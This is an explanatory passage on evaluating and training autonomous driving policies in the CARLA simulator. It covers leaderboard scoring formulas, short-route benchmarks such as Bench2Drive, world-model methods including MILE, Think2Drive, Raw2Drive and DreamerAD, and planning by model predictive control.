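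Every system scored near the bottom, so the ranking was little help in judging which was better. Bench2Drive, a benchmark from 2024, therefore splits the test into 220 short routes, each with a single hard scenario. The routes cover 44 scenario types, with five routes for each, in different places and weather. Bench2Drive also supplies a common set of training data. Most groups had previously recorded their own, which made it hard to tell whether one system beat another because of its method or its data.

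### The driving score

All versions of the leaderboard use the same basic formula:

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction penalty starts at 1 and falls with every mistake. In Leaderboards 1.0 and 2.0, each mistake multiplies it by a fixed factor. If p is the factor for one kind of infraction and n the number of times it happens, the penalty is the product over all kinds:

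penalty = p₁ⁿ¹ × p₂ⁿ² × …

Leaderboard 2.1, which replaced 2.0 in March 2025, has the same routes and scenarios but a different penalty. Each kind of infraction now has a coefficient c, and

penalty = 1 ÷ (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

The values below come from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

| Infraction | Factor p in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 | Penalty in 2.1 after one |
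|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Taking over 4 minutes in a blocked scenario | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | 0.70 at worst | up to 0.40 | 0.71 at worst |
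| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists the same factors for collisions, red lights and stop signs, but not the other three rows. In every version, distance driven off the road does not count towards the score. The run ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route or does nothing for 180 seconds. The overall score is the average of the route scores.

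A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42 in version 2.0 and 100 ÷ (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 48 in version 2.1. The two versions give nearly the same score for a single infraction, but the scores diverge as infractions accumulate, which is why the formula changed.

Suppose that a poor driver hits another vehicle once every kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. In version 2.0, the driver scores 100 × 0.60¹⁰, or 0.6, for finishing the route, but 20 × 0.60² = 7.2, twelve times as much, for stopping after 2 kilometres. According to a notice from the CARLA team, participants had found that the best strategy was to end the run partway, and part of the competition had become choosing when to stop. In version 2.1, the same driver scores 12.5 for finishing and 8.3 for stopping after 2 kilometres. If infractions come at a steady rate, driving further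 now always raises the score.

The team's claim that stopping early will no longer raise a score is true only when infractions occur at a steady rate. A car that has driven 80% of its route without a mistake, and would hit one vehicle in the remainder, scores 80 if it stops and 59 if it carries on. Software that can recognise a scenario it handles badly can therefore still score higher by stopping before it.

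The team also advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1. The poor driver above scores 0.6 under version 2.0 and 12.5 under version 2.1 for the same driving.

### Why longer routes score lower

Li and colleagues also point out that the older formula can give a car a lower score on a longer route even when it drives equally well. Suppose a car commits 0.2 infractions per kilometre, each of which multiplies its score by 0.8, and always finishes. On a 5-kilometre route it commits one infraction and scores 0.80 (80 on the leaderboard's scale). On a 10-kilometre route it commits two and scores 0.8² = 0.64. The newer formula reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. With the equivalent coefficient of 0.25, the scores are 0.80 and 0.67.

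Their answer is the weighted driving score, which divides the number of infractions of each kind by the scenario density before applying the factors:

weighted score = route completion × p₁^(n₁/d) × p₂^(n₂/d) × …

where d is the density. On the official Leaderboard 2.0 routes, the same driving by their planner, Think2Drive, earned a driving score of 56.8 and a weighted score of 91.7.

This corrects for how many hard situations the route has per kilometre. Whether it also corrects for length depends on how one measures density. Those two scores, together with the 98.6% of the route that the planner completed, imply a density of between seven and eight, which fits 60 scenarios over 7 to 10 kilometres. So d appears to be the number of scenarios per kilometre. With six per kilometre, the car in the example gets 0.8^(1/6) = 0.96 on the short route and 0.8^(2/6) = 0.93 on the long one, so it still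 scores lower on the long route, but by less. Dividing the exponent by the total number of scenarios on each route instead, 30 and 60, would give equal scores.

The weighted score also penalizes infractions very lightly. At the same density, a car that hits one pedestrian and finishes its route scores 100 × 0.5^(1/6), or about 89 out of 100.

### The case for short routes

A simpler solution is to make all the routes short and put one scenario in each, as Bench2Drive does. Suppose two planners always finish their routes, but one handles 90% of scenarios cleanly and the other 80%, and each failure is a collision with a vehicle. For the better planner, a scenario multiplies the penalty by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 on average. On a long route with 60 scenarios, its expected score is 100 × 0.96⁶⁰, or about 9. The other planner averages 0.92 per scenario, so its expected score is below 1. Both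 scores are very low, and it would take many runs to measure the difference between them reliably.

On routes with one scenario each, the same planners have driving scores of 96 and 92. Their success rates, the share of routes finished in time and without an infraction, differ more, at 90% and 80%. Benchmarks with short routes usually report both measures.

Short routes also make failures easier to diagnose. If a car gets stuck at the fifth of 60 scenarios on a long route, the remaining 55 go untested. Li and colleagues built a set of short routes, CornerCaseRepo, for this reason. Each route is under 300 metres long and contains at most one type of scenario.

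The drawback of short routes is that the car gets a fresh start after every mistake. It never has to recover from a bad position and then drive for another ten minutes, and slightly slow driving may lower its score very little, as in NAVSIM. There are also only 220 routes. A 70% success rate on them has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a lead of 2 or 3 points over a rival could easily be chance. Each scenario type has only five routes, so one route changes the result for that type by 20 points.

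### What a high score can mean

A CARLA score is hard to interpret without knowing what information the software received, because a planner with privileged information from the simulator has an easier task than one that relies on cameras. The official leaderboard bans privileged information. Entrants choose between a track with sensors only and one that adds a detailed map, each with its own ranking. Many research papers run CARLA on their own computers, where the ban doesn't apply. Think2Drive, for instance, received the exact position of every nearby vehicle and the state of the traffic lights. When Li and colleagues trained a network called TCP to imitate Think2Drive from raw sensor data, TCP did much worse. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of perception and to the imitation process.

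Hand-written rules can do very well in CARLA when they have privileged information. The best-known example is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that researchers at the University of Tübingen released in 2024. It follows the given route, shifts its path sideways around obstacles, predicts the other vehicles' motion with simple equations and brakes if the paths would overlap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can solve all the scenarios in Leaderboard 2.0, but object that it needs different hand-tuned settings for different scenarios. This is a serious problem for driving on real roads, where nobody tells the car which scenario it is in, but it matters less if the program only has to demonstrate good driving for a network to imitate. PDM-Lite is also a useful baseline, because a learned planner that solves the same scenarios with the same privileged information has not done anything in CARLA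 that rules cannot do, though it may have taken much less manual work.

CornerCaseRepo and Bench2Drive both test driving software on the same types of scenario used in training. CornerCaseRepo has 1,600 training routes and 390 test routes, with all 39 scenario types in both sets, and Bench2Drive uses its 44 types for both training and testing. A good result on either benchmark means that the software can handle a familiar type of event in a new place or in different weather, but not necessarily a new type of event, which a later benchmark, Fail2Drive, tests.

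Averages can hide specific weaknesses as well. Think2Drive succeeded in every test where the car ahead braked hard, but in only 61% of those where it had to pass an accident on a two-way street. The driving score also hides how failures are distributed. Suppose one system finishes every short route but hits one vehicle on each, while another drives 60% of the routes perfectly and never leaves the start on the rest. Under the older formula, both have a driving score of 60, but their success rates are 0% and 60%.

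The penalties are judgments about how bad each mistake is, and some imply strange trade-offs. In Leaderboard 2.0, running two red lights multiplies the score by 0.49 (0.70²), a slightly harsher penalty than the 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. In version 2.1, it takes three red lights to exceed the pedestrian penalty. Few people would accept either trade-off on a real street. An optimiser trained on the driving score will follow these trade-offs, which is the kind of problem Knox and colleagues found in rewards for driving.

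### Why CARLA became the standard

Researchers had no good alternative to CARLA in 2017. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that even one robotic car takes considerable money and staff, and that one car is far too few to collect all the rare events needed for training and testing. The open-source racing simulator TORCS had no pedestrians or junctions. *Grand Theft Auto V* had both, but researchers could not control its scenes in any detail or get a report when the car broke a traffic rule. CARLA provided all of these features for free, along with buildings and vehicles made by its own artists. As in any simulator, a policy could also make dangerous mistakes during training, such as hitting a child, without hurting anyone.

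CARLA's other attraction is that experiments are repeatable. Its traffic manager has had a deterministic mode since December 2020, according to CARLA's release history, and the simulator can record a run and replay it exactly. Two planners can therefore start from the same scene with the same traffic. Their actions then change what happens, and papers often average several runs.

Because CARLA's graphics take so much computing, Dosovitskiy and colleagues limited their reinforcement learner to 10 million steps. OpenGigaflow, a newer simulator that computes only how road users move and omits realistic images, runs about 10 million steps per second on eight graphics processors, counting one step for each simulated driver. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report that policies trained in it came close to the best results on several planning benchmarks without training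 on them. The policies learned entirely on CARLA's maps, so the two simulators are partly complementary.

AlpaSim is instead designed to make the images more realistic through neural rendering, in which a network produces the camera views. Unlike in NAVSIM, the car can keep replanning as the scene develops. The research group KE:SAI is running a public competition on AlpaSim with NVIDIA and the laboratory OpenDriveLab, as KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains. CARLA's yearly competition did not take place in 2025, though the CARLA team encouraged researchers to keep using the leaderboard on their own machines.

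With more simulators available, researchers can check whether a good score depends on the benchmark, but so far few have done so. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), earlier driving models with fully public code and data either used a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each benchmark. KE:SAI reported results on six benchmarks for its own camera-based policy, released in November 2026.

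## Training a driving policy with a world model

Most camera-based policies tested in CARLA learn by imitation. Researchers have added world models to the training of driving policies in two ways. Some policies still imitate a demonstrator but also learn to predict what will happen next. Others use reinforcement learning in imagination, where the world model's predictions replace much of the driving in the simulator. This lets the policy try actions that no demonstrator took, but while imitation needs only recordings, training in imagination also needs a reward and a model that can predict the results of mistakes.

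### Imitating while learning to predict

The best-known early example of the first approach is MILE, from the self-driving company Wayve and the University of Cambridge. In *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving*, Hu, Corrado and colleagues (2022) recorded 32 hours of driving by Roach, a reinforcement learning policy with privileged information, in four CARLA towns and four kinds of weather. MILE received only a front camera image, the car's speed and a small map of the route.

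MILE has the main parts of an RSSM, including a memory, a predictor and an encoder. The encoder estimates how far away each part of the image is and uses these distances to arrange the image features in a bird's-eye view. It then compresses that view, together with the route and the speed, into 512 numbers. Instead of a reward head, MILE has a policy, which turns the latent state into steering and acceleration. The training loss has four terms:

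loss = image error + bird's-eye-view error + action error + KL[encoder ‖ predictor]

The first two terms measure how well the decoders reconstruct the camera image and a labelled bird's-eye view. The third compares the policy's action with the demonstrator's. The last is a matching term like those in DreamerV3. MILE can also drive for a while without images, because the policy can choose an action from a predicted state and the model can then predict the next state.

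Hu and colleagues tested MILE in a fifth town, in weather that was not in the training data. Its driving score was 61.1, compared with 46.5 for LAV, the best earlier system, and 88.4 for the demonstrator. MILE beat LAV because it completed more of the distance, 97.4% compared with 69.8%. Its infraction penalty was worse, at 0.63 compared with 0.73 (higher is better), though a car that drives further has more chances to make mistakes.

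The researchers removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The figures after ± show the spread over three runs.

| Version | Driving score | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full MILE | 61.1 ± 3.2 | 7,621 ± 460 |
| No matching term | 63.3 ± 2.2 | 6,084 ± 1,429 |
| Single image, no memory or prediction | 59.6 ± 3.6 | 6,630 ± 168 |
| No distance estimates | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 4,564 ± 1,791 |
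| No bird's-eye-view labels | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 7,183 ± 107 |

Removing the matching term raised MILE's driving score by 2.2 points, which is within the spread between runs, so this comparison gives no evidence that learning to predict made MILE safer. Only the cumulative reward fell. The reward also depends on how close the car stays to the middle of its lane and whether its speed is suitable, so the matching term may have improved lane keeping and speed control. This is uncertain because the reward varied a lot between runs without the term.

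The version of MILE that used a single image had no memory and made no predictions, yet it scored 59.6, well above LAV. Most of MILE's lead over earlier systems therefore can't have come from its world model. The bird's-eye-view labels had a larger effect on the driving score.

MILE's predictions were good enough to drive on for short periods. Hu and colleagues switched the camera input off and on during a drive, as if sun glare were blinding the car. MILE could rely on its predictions for up to 30% of the drive and still do as well as with the camera on throughout. This ability is useful, but it doesn't show that learning to predict improves the policy when the camera is working.

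The experiments also compared a vector with a grid for the latent state. Replacing the 512-number vector with grids made driving worse, and the largest grid cut the cumulative reward to 5,637. The drop was even larger when the model ran continuously without resetting its memory. With the vector, running continuously worked about as well as recomputing the state from the last 12 images and was seven times faster.

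### Prediction as an extra training signal

MILE learns what to do only in situations that the demonstrator reached, so covariate shift remains a problem. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Latent Space Generative World Models* (Popov and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) addresses this with a latent world model. During training, the policy acts inside the world model, and the loss pulls the resulting latent states towards those in the human's recording. If the policy starts to steer around a parked van too late, the world model predicts a state in which the car is too close to the van, and the policy learns to bring the car back towards the recorded path.

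DAgger teaches recovery too, but it needs a demonstrator to label each new situation. In NVIDIA's method, the world model generates the new situations and the existing recording is the target. This works only if the model correctly predicts what happens slightly off the recorded path, where it has little data. The researchers report better closed-loop driving than earlier methods in CARLA, and recovery from deliberate disturbances in both CARLA and NVIDIA's own simulator.

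LAW, a method from *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (2025), uses prediction more modestly, as an extra training signal. Its network plans a path, then predicts the features of the next camera frame from the current features and that path. The training loss compares this prediction with the features of the real next frame. To predict where an oncoming car will be, the encoder has to capture the car's speed, which the planner also needs. This training signal requires no human labels, because the next frame is already in the recording.

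Later methods predict further ahead. *DeepSight* (2026) applies long-range prediction of latent states to Bench2Drive. In *Latent-WAM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the next frame alone contains too little information about how road users affect each other over time. Their world model predicts several future frames, along with the car's speed and acceleration. They discard it after training, so it doesn't slow down the car's decisions. Latent-WAM scored 89.3 on the second version of NAVSIM, 3.2 points above the best earlier system trained without perception labels. Some of that lead may come from a separate part of the method, which teaches the encoder about three-dimensional geometry.

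### Practising in imagination

Think2Drive, the DreamerV3-based planner from 2024, learns by reinforcement learning instead. Its training alternates between CARLA and the world model. The policy first drives in CARLA with privileged information, and the world model then trains on samples from the recorded drives.

The policy then trains inside the model. The encoder turns a recorded observation into a latent state, and the policy picks one of 30 combinations of steering, throttle and brake. The model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the drive ends. The policy then chooses again from the predicted state, and the process continues for 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds at ten decisions a second. A graphics processor can run hundreds of these rollouts in parallel, far faster than CARLA can simulate the same amount of driving.

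Li and colleagues stop after 15 steps because prediction errors accumulate. But 1.5 seconds is too short to show whether it was a good idea to overtake a van. A second network, the critic, therefore estimates the return from the last predicted state onwards. In simplified form, the value of a rollout is

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₄ + γ¹⁵V(s₁₅)

where r is the predicted reward at each step, V is the critic's estimate and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

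Suppose γ is 0.99 and the car is waiting behind the van. In one rollout it pulls out at once and receives a reward of 1 at each step, which adds up to 14.0 after discounting. It ends up beside the van with an oncoming car close ahead, and the critic estimates the value of that state as 20. The return is 14.0 + 0.86 × 20 = 31.2. In another rollout the car waits and receives no reward, but the critic estimates the value of its final state as 60 because the road will soon be clear. The return is higher, at 0.86 × 60 = 51.6, so the policy shifts towards waiting. In this example the decision depends almost entirely on the critic, which has to learn the value of each state from many overlapping rollouts.

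The reward encourages a safe speed and progress along the route, and penalises drifting from the middle of the lane and abrupt steering. A standard Dreamer set-up with this reward did not perform well enough in CARLA's hard scenarios, so Li and colleagues changed the training in several ways.

Different scenarios require opposite habits. Keeping a long distance helps when the car ahead brakes suddenly, but a car that always keeps its distance can't merge into dense traffic. Because keeping back is easier to learn, the policy tended to get stuck in that habit. Partway through training, the researchers therefore reset all the policy's weights to random values but kept the world model. The new policy could learn quickly because the world model already predicted rewards well.

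The policy also learns very little from most recorded moments. Ten seconds at a red light, for example, produce 100 nearly identical records. The researchers therefore drew half of the training samples from the moments just before a drive ended, when the policy or the world model had often made a mistake. They also started with simple lane following and turns, and gradually increased how often they trained the policy, up to four times as often as the world model. In tests over 500,000 steps, leaving out the resets or the simple early tasks hurt performance the most.

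The final Think2Drive system trained for three days on one graphics processor. It achieved a driving score of 56.8 on the official "devtest" routes of Leaderboard 2.0 and completed 98.6% of the distance. *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Think2Drive scored 43.8 and completed 78.2% on a separate set of official validation routes.

Li and colleagues also used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a model-free policy, meaning one that learns without a world model. They kept their other techniques. On their own short routes, where every scenario gets a fresh start, this policy scored 57.5 and Think2Drive scored 83.8. That is a large difference, and a fairer measure of what the world model added than the scores on the official routes, which exaggerate the difference. The model-free policy's driving score there was only 0.7. It completed just 1% of the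 distance, so it must have failed near the start of most routes, and it never reached the later scenarios.

Think2Drive attributes the poor results of PPO, a model-free method, to settling too early on a poor strategy and learning from noisier rewards than a world model provides. Jaeger and colleagues later trained a much better model-free driver in CARLA by simplifying the reward and using far more samples. PPO's failure in Think2Drive is therefore stronger evidence against the reward and amount of training used there than against model-free training in general.

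### From privileged information to cameras

A real car doesn't have Think2Drive's exact map of nearby traffic. Raw2Drive adapts the method to cameras and motion sensors. Its training begins like Think2Drive's, with a world model and a policy that both use privileged information. A second world model then learns to produce the same latent states from camera images. The loss that guides it is

loss = βₑ × MSE(e, ê) + βₕ × MSE(h, ĥ) + βₛ × KL[s ‖ ŝ]

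Here e is the encoded observation, h the memory and s the random part of the state. The hats mark the camera model's versions, MSE is the mean squared error, and each β is a weight. The camera model only has to recover the information that the privileged model uses, so it doesn't have to reconstruct every pixel of several video streams.

Yang and colleagues draw a value for the random part of the state once, from the camera model, and use it in both models. If each model drew its own value, one might predict that an oncoming car will brake and the other that it will keep going. Training would then push the camera model to correct a difference that arose by chance, and such differences would grow with every step.

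The camera-based policy is trained in the camera model, while the privileged model runs in parallel on the same actions. The privileged model predicts the rewards and determines when an imagined drive ends. After training, the car needs only the camera model and its policy.

Yang and colleagues found that the system performed worse on ten difficult Bench2Drive routes when the camera model had its own reward and termination heads, although that arrangement may seem more direct. With a decoder for the bird's-eye view as its only head, the system scored 83.5. Adding a reward head cut the score to 46.6, and adding a termination head as well cut it to 34.5. The average number of successful routes fell from 7.5 to 2.2 out of ten.

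They attribute this to rewards that can change suddenly when the images barely do. Frames taken just before and just after a car touches another car's bumper look almost the same, but the drive continues after the first and ends at the second. A network that has to predict this from pixels receives contradictory training signals. The privileged model has an easier task because its input contains the exact positions. With only ten test routes, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the drop is too large to dismiss as noise.

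The policy trained with privileged information can run directly on the camera model's latent states, because the two models use the same kind of state. In another test on the same routes, it scored 58.4 when run this way and 83.5 after further practice in the camera model. The practice lets the policy adjust to the camera model's errors.

On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, Raw2Drive scored 71.36 and succeeded on 50%. Think2Drive, which uses privileged information, scored 91.85 and succeeded on 85%. The best imitation learner in the same comparison scored 64.22. On the long official routes, Raw2Drive scored only 3.56 on the devtest set and 4.12 on the validation set. Yang and colleagues object that long routes are a poor test because they begin with leaving a parking space, and a collision there can end the whole run. This objection is reasonable, but Think2Drive nearly always finished the same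 devtest routes, so most of the gap between the two must come from Raw2Drive having to work with cameras.

### Where these methods stand on Bench2Drive

Raw2Drive's lead over imitation learning did not last. In June 2026, it ranked eleventh on Bench2Drive. AlignDrive, an imitation learner that plans its path first and then its speed, led with a score of 89.07. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest comparison, from October, in which TFv6 leads with 94.70.

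The ranking lists Raw2Drive at 74.36, but the paper reports 71.36. The two figures differ in a single digit, which suggests a typing error, although a later run could also explain the difference. The paper's figure matches the ranking's score for another system, ReCogDrive, but the two systems were probably not mixed up, because *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, also gives 71.36 for ReCogDrive. The lower figure for Raw2Drive is safer to use because it comes with a description of the experiment. It would move Raw2Drive down to a tie for fifteenth place in the June ranking.

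The table below compares the world-model policies with other systems. The CLEAR result comes from Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), and the others come from Aghajanzadeh and colleagues and the Raw2Drive paper.

| System | Training | Input when driving | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | Imitation of a rule-based expert | Cameras and lidar | 94.7 | 82.1% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning in imagination | Privileged information | 91.9 | 85.4% |
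| SparseDriveV2 | Imitation of Think2Drive | Sensors | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| AlignDrive | Imitation of Think2Drive | Sensors | 89.1 | 73.2% |
| CLEAR | Imitation, then reinforcement learning in CARLA | Camera | 86.8 | 69.5% |
| SimLingo | Imitation of a rule-based expert | Camera | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| Raw2Drive | Reinforcement learning in imagination | Cameras | 71.4 | 50.2% |
| UniAD | Imitation of Think2Drive | Cameras | 45.8 | 16.4% |

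None of the leading sensor-based systems trained on driving simulated by a world model. However, SparseDriveV2 and AlignDrive benefited from a world model indirectly, because they learned from Bench2Drive's standard training data. Think2Drive, a policy that learned to drive with a world model, generated that data. Both systems now come within 3 points of Think2Drive's driving score without the privileged information it had.

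Think2Drive may not be the best teacher, though. TFv6 learned from a version of the rule-based expert PDM-Lite that responds only to what the student's cameras can see. This avoids demonstrations in which an expert with perfect knowledge brakes for something the student can't see. PDM-Lite is also more consistent. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran each expert three times through a scenario in which the car ahead brakes hard. PDM-Lite drove at identical speeds each time, while Think2Drive's speed at the same point on the route varied by about 3 metres per second. A model trained to imitate Think2Drive can therefore be given different speeds to copy for nearly the same scene.

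To reduce this problem, they built a planner that imitates the expert's path but not its speed. The planner judges each possible speed by whether it would lead to a collision or a missed stop. Adding it to UniAD and VAD, two older systems trained on Think2Drive's driving, raised their scores by 28.5 and 32.7 points. Adding it to TFv6 lowered the score by 2.4 points. The researchers conclude that not imitating speed helps most when the expert is inconsistent. The older systems also had much more room to improve, so the expert's inconsistency may explain only part of the difference. Still, human drivers are inconsistent too, so a method that needs a perfectly consistent expert would be hard to use with recordings of real driving.

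CLEAR is the most direct rival to Raw2Drive because it also trains a camera-based policy by reinforcement learning, but without a world model. It starts from a vision-language network that has already learned to drive by imitation. It then uses PPO to learn small corrections to the planned path and speed while driving in CARLA. Shi and colleagues ran 64 copies of CARLA at once and collected 100 million samples in about six days.

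CLEAR's 15-point lead over Raw2Drive doesn't show that practising in CARLA works better than practising in imagination, because SimLingo, the imitation learner that CLEAR builds on, already scores 85.1. A version of CLEAR with the same language model as SimLingo scores 85.9, so reinforcement learning added less than a point on these short routes. It helped much more on longer routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, where the same version of CLEAR scored 37.4 and SimLingo scored 13.1. Raw2Drive was not part of that test.

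### Practising on real recordings

Several successors to Think2Drive and Raw2Drive appeared in 2026. The most ambitious, *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), applies practice in imagination to recordings of real driving. It starts with Epona, a model that generates driving video by removing noise in 100 steps. Epona takes about 2 seconds per frame, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it to take one large step in place of two smaller ones, and extended this until a single step was enough. A prediction now takes 0.03 seconds, and the policy trains on the latent features, so the images don't have to be generated.

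A separate network scores each imagined path on eight measures, including collisions and progress, at half-second intervals over four seconds. To train this network, the researchers used NAVSIM's simple simulation to score many possible paths for each recorded scene.

The policy learns by comparing paths from the same starting point. For a group of sampled paths, the advantage of each one is

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

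GRPO compares paths with each other, so it doesn't need a critic. If four paths score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The best path has an advantage of 1 and the worst has −1.67, so the policy becomes more likely to choose the best path and less likely to choose the worst.

The world model learned mostly from good human driving, so its predictions become unreliable for unusual paths. Yang, Zheng and colleagues therefore train the scoring network only on paths that end within 10 metres lengthwise and 5 metres sideways of the human's path, and within 20 degrees of its direction. This reduces the risk of model exploitation, in which a policy benefits from the model's errors. It also gives the policy little practice at recovering from serious mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for using reinforcement learning.

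DreamerAD started with Epona's policy and improved it through practice in imagination, raising its score on the second version of NAVSIM from 85.1 to 87.7. The new policy had fewer collisions and stayed on the road more often, but made slightly less progress. Latent-WAM scored higher, at 89.3, using only imitation and prediction. On the first version of NAVSIM, DreamerAD scored 88.7 and ReCogDrive 90.8, a difference that Yang, Zheng and colleagues attribute to ReCogDrive's stronger image encoder.

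### Better drivers or cheaper training

The main evidence that world models improve driving comes from comparisons in which little else changed. Think2Drive beat its model-free version by 26 points on short routes, and DreamerAD gained 2.6 points over its starting model. But in MILE, the driving score did not depend on the matching term.

DreamerAD's gain is also hard to attribute to the world model itself, because the experiment compared a policy trained with reinforcement learning to one trained without it. This shows that reinforcement learning helps, but not that it helps more in a world model than the same training would elsewhere. Only the Think2Drive experiment tested that, and both of its policies had limited training.

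More generally, there is reason to doubt that imagination can produce a better policy than unlimited practice in the simulator. Everything the world model learns about traffic comes from recordings, and given enough time, a policy could learn the same things directly from CARLA, without the model's errors. A world model's advantage is that it can use each recording many times. From one recorded moment behind a van, the policy can try pulling out, waiting and edging forward, while CARLA would have to simulate each attempt separately.

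CARLA's limitations support the view that world models mainly reduce the time and hardware needed for training. The simulator is slow, and running many copies at once is awkward. Shi and colleagues report frequent crashes, and Li and colleagues found that loading a new route took more than 40 seconds. CLEAR needed 32 GPUs just to run the simulator, plus eight more powerful ones for the policy. Think2Drive needed one GPU in total, although it didn't have to process camera images.

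A world model is less certain to save computation when the input is camera images. Raw2Drive took 64 days of processor time on modern chips, or 40 if an existing Think2Drive model was available. UniAD, which learns by imitation, took roughly 30 days but drives much worse. DreamerAD's reinforcement learning took only eight hours on 32 processors, but preparing the world model and the scoring network took about 11 days on the same machines, for a total of about 360 processor-days. These totals are only a rough guide because the types of processor differ, but they suggest that a world model for camera images can take more computation to build than it saves, unless researchers reuse it for many policies.

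Two newer methods train a policy in both a world model and a simulator. Practice in the world model takes little compute, and the simulator limits the effect of the world model's errors. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) mixes the policy's experience in the simulator with short world-model rollouts that start from states the policy reached there. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator than CARLA, this worked better than DreamerV3 or model-free training. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trains a policy in the world model and then refines it in CARLA, with six parallel attempts at each scenario.

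A recording of real driving can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, and developers can't let a policy practise dangerous mistakes on public roads. They can reconstruct the recorded scene in a simulator, but they then have to model how the other drivers would have reacted. A learned world model gives the policy another way to practise, so it can be worth having even when it is expensive to train and no better than a good simulator would be.

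## Comparing candidate plans while driving

A policy trained in imagination does all of its rollouts before the drive. On the road, it turns each observation directly into an action. A world model can also run in the car, where the planner uses it at each decision to predict the results of several plans and choose one. This takes more computing in the car, but the choice then depends on predictions about the current scene as well as on what was learned in training.

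Many driving systems with a world model don't compare candidate plans while driving. Latent-WAM (Wang, Zheng and colleagues) drops its world model after training. *DriveLaW* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) passes the internal features of a video-generating world model to a network that outputs a single path, so there are no alternatives to compare.

### Model predictive control

The standard procedure for planning with a model is model predictive control. The planner proposes a set of candidate plans for the next few seconds, uses the world model to predict the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and selects the best plan. The car carries out only the first part of that plan, perhaps a tenth of a second of driving, before the planner starts again from a new observation. It replans this often because the next camera image may contradict the predictions behind the rest of the plan, for example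 if an oncoming driver speeds up.

In symbols, the planner looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that maximise

score = Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ × [progress(ŝₖ) − λ × risk(ŝₖ)], for k = 1 to H

with ŝₖ₊₁ = M(ŝₖ, aₖ)

Here M is the world model, ŝ₀ is the latent state of the current scene and H is the number of steps in the rollout. As before, γ gives later steps less weight. The number λ sets how much progress the planner gives up to avoid risk. Some planners also add a learned estimate of the last state's value, like the one the critic produces in Think2Drive.

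Suppose a car is behind a parked van while another car approaches in the opposite lane. For each of three plans, the world model predicts the car's progress over the next four seconds and the chance of a collision. To keep the arithmetic simple, each plan's score is the progress in metres minus λ times the chance of a collision.

| Plan | Progress | Collision risk | Score if λ = 100 | Score if λ = 1,000 | Score if λ = 2,000 |
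|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out at once | 30 m | 4% | 26 | −10 | −50 |
| Edge out, then pass | 18 m | 1% | 17 | 8 | −2 |
| Wait | 3 m | 0% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At λ = 100, each percentage point of risk cancels out 1 metre of progress, and the car pulls out at once. It edges out instead when λ rises above 400, and waits when λ rises above 1,500, although the world model's predictions stay the same.

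The planner repeats this comparison at every step. Once the oncoming car has passed, the predicted risk of pulling out might fall to 0.2%. At λ = 2,000, pulling out would then score 26, so the car would pull out. But if the model kept predicting the original risks after the road had cleared, the car would stay behind the van indefinitely.

### Searching for a good plan

A planner can't try every plan. Think2Drive's 30 actions allow about 590 trillion ten-step sequences. The simplest solution is to compare a fixed set of candidates, usually typical paths from recordings of human driving. A graphics processor can roll them all out in parallel, but the best path for an unusual scene may not be in the set.

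The cross-entropy method searches in rounds. Suppose the planner only has to decide how many seconds to wait before passing the van. It draws 100 waiting times from a bell curve centred on 3 seconds and uses the world model to score each one. If the ten best are all close to 5 seconds, it fits a new, narrower bell curve to those ten and draws another 100 times. After several rounds, the samples gather around one good plan. For a real plan, the bell curve covers the steering and speed at every step.

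The method can have trouble when there are two separate good options. In some of the best samples, the planning car may pull out well before the oncoming car arrives, and in others after it has gone. A single bell curve fitted to both groups is centred between them, at the time when the oncoming car is alongside the van. Later rounds usually settle on one group, because the samples in the middle score badly.

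Gradient search starts from one plan and improves it in small steps. Because the world model is a neural network, the planner can calculate how the score would change if it altered each action slightly, and then adjust all the actions in the direction that raises the score:

a ← a + η × ∂score/∂a

where η is the step size. This takes far fewer rollouts than random sampling, but it can get stuck. If the starting plan pulls out just ahead of the oncoming car, waiting slightly longer makes a collision more likely, so the search never reaches the safe gap behind that car.

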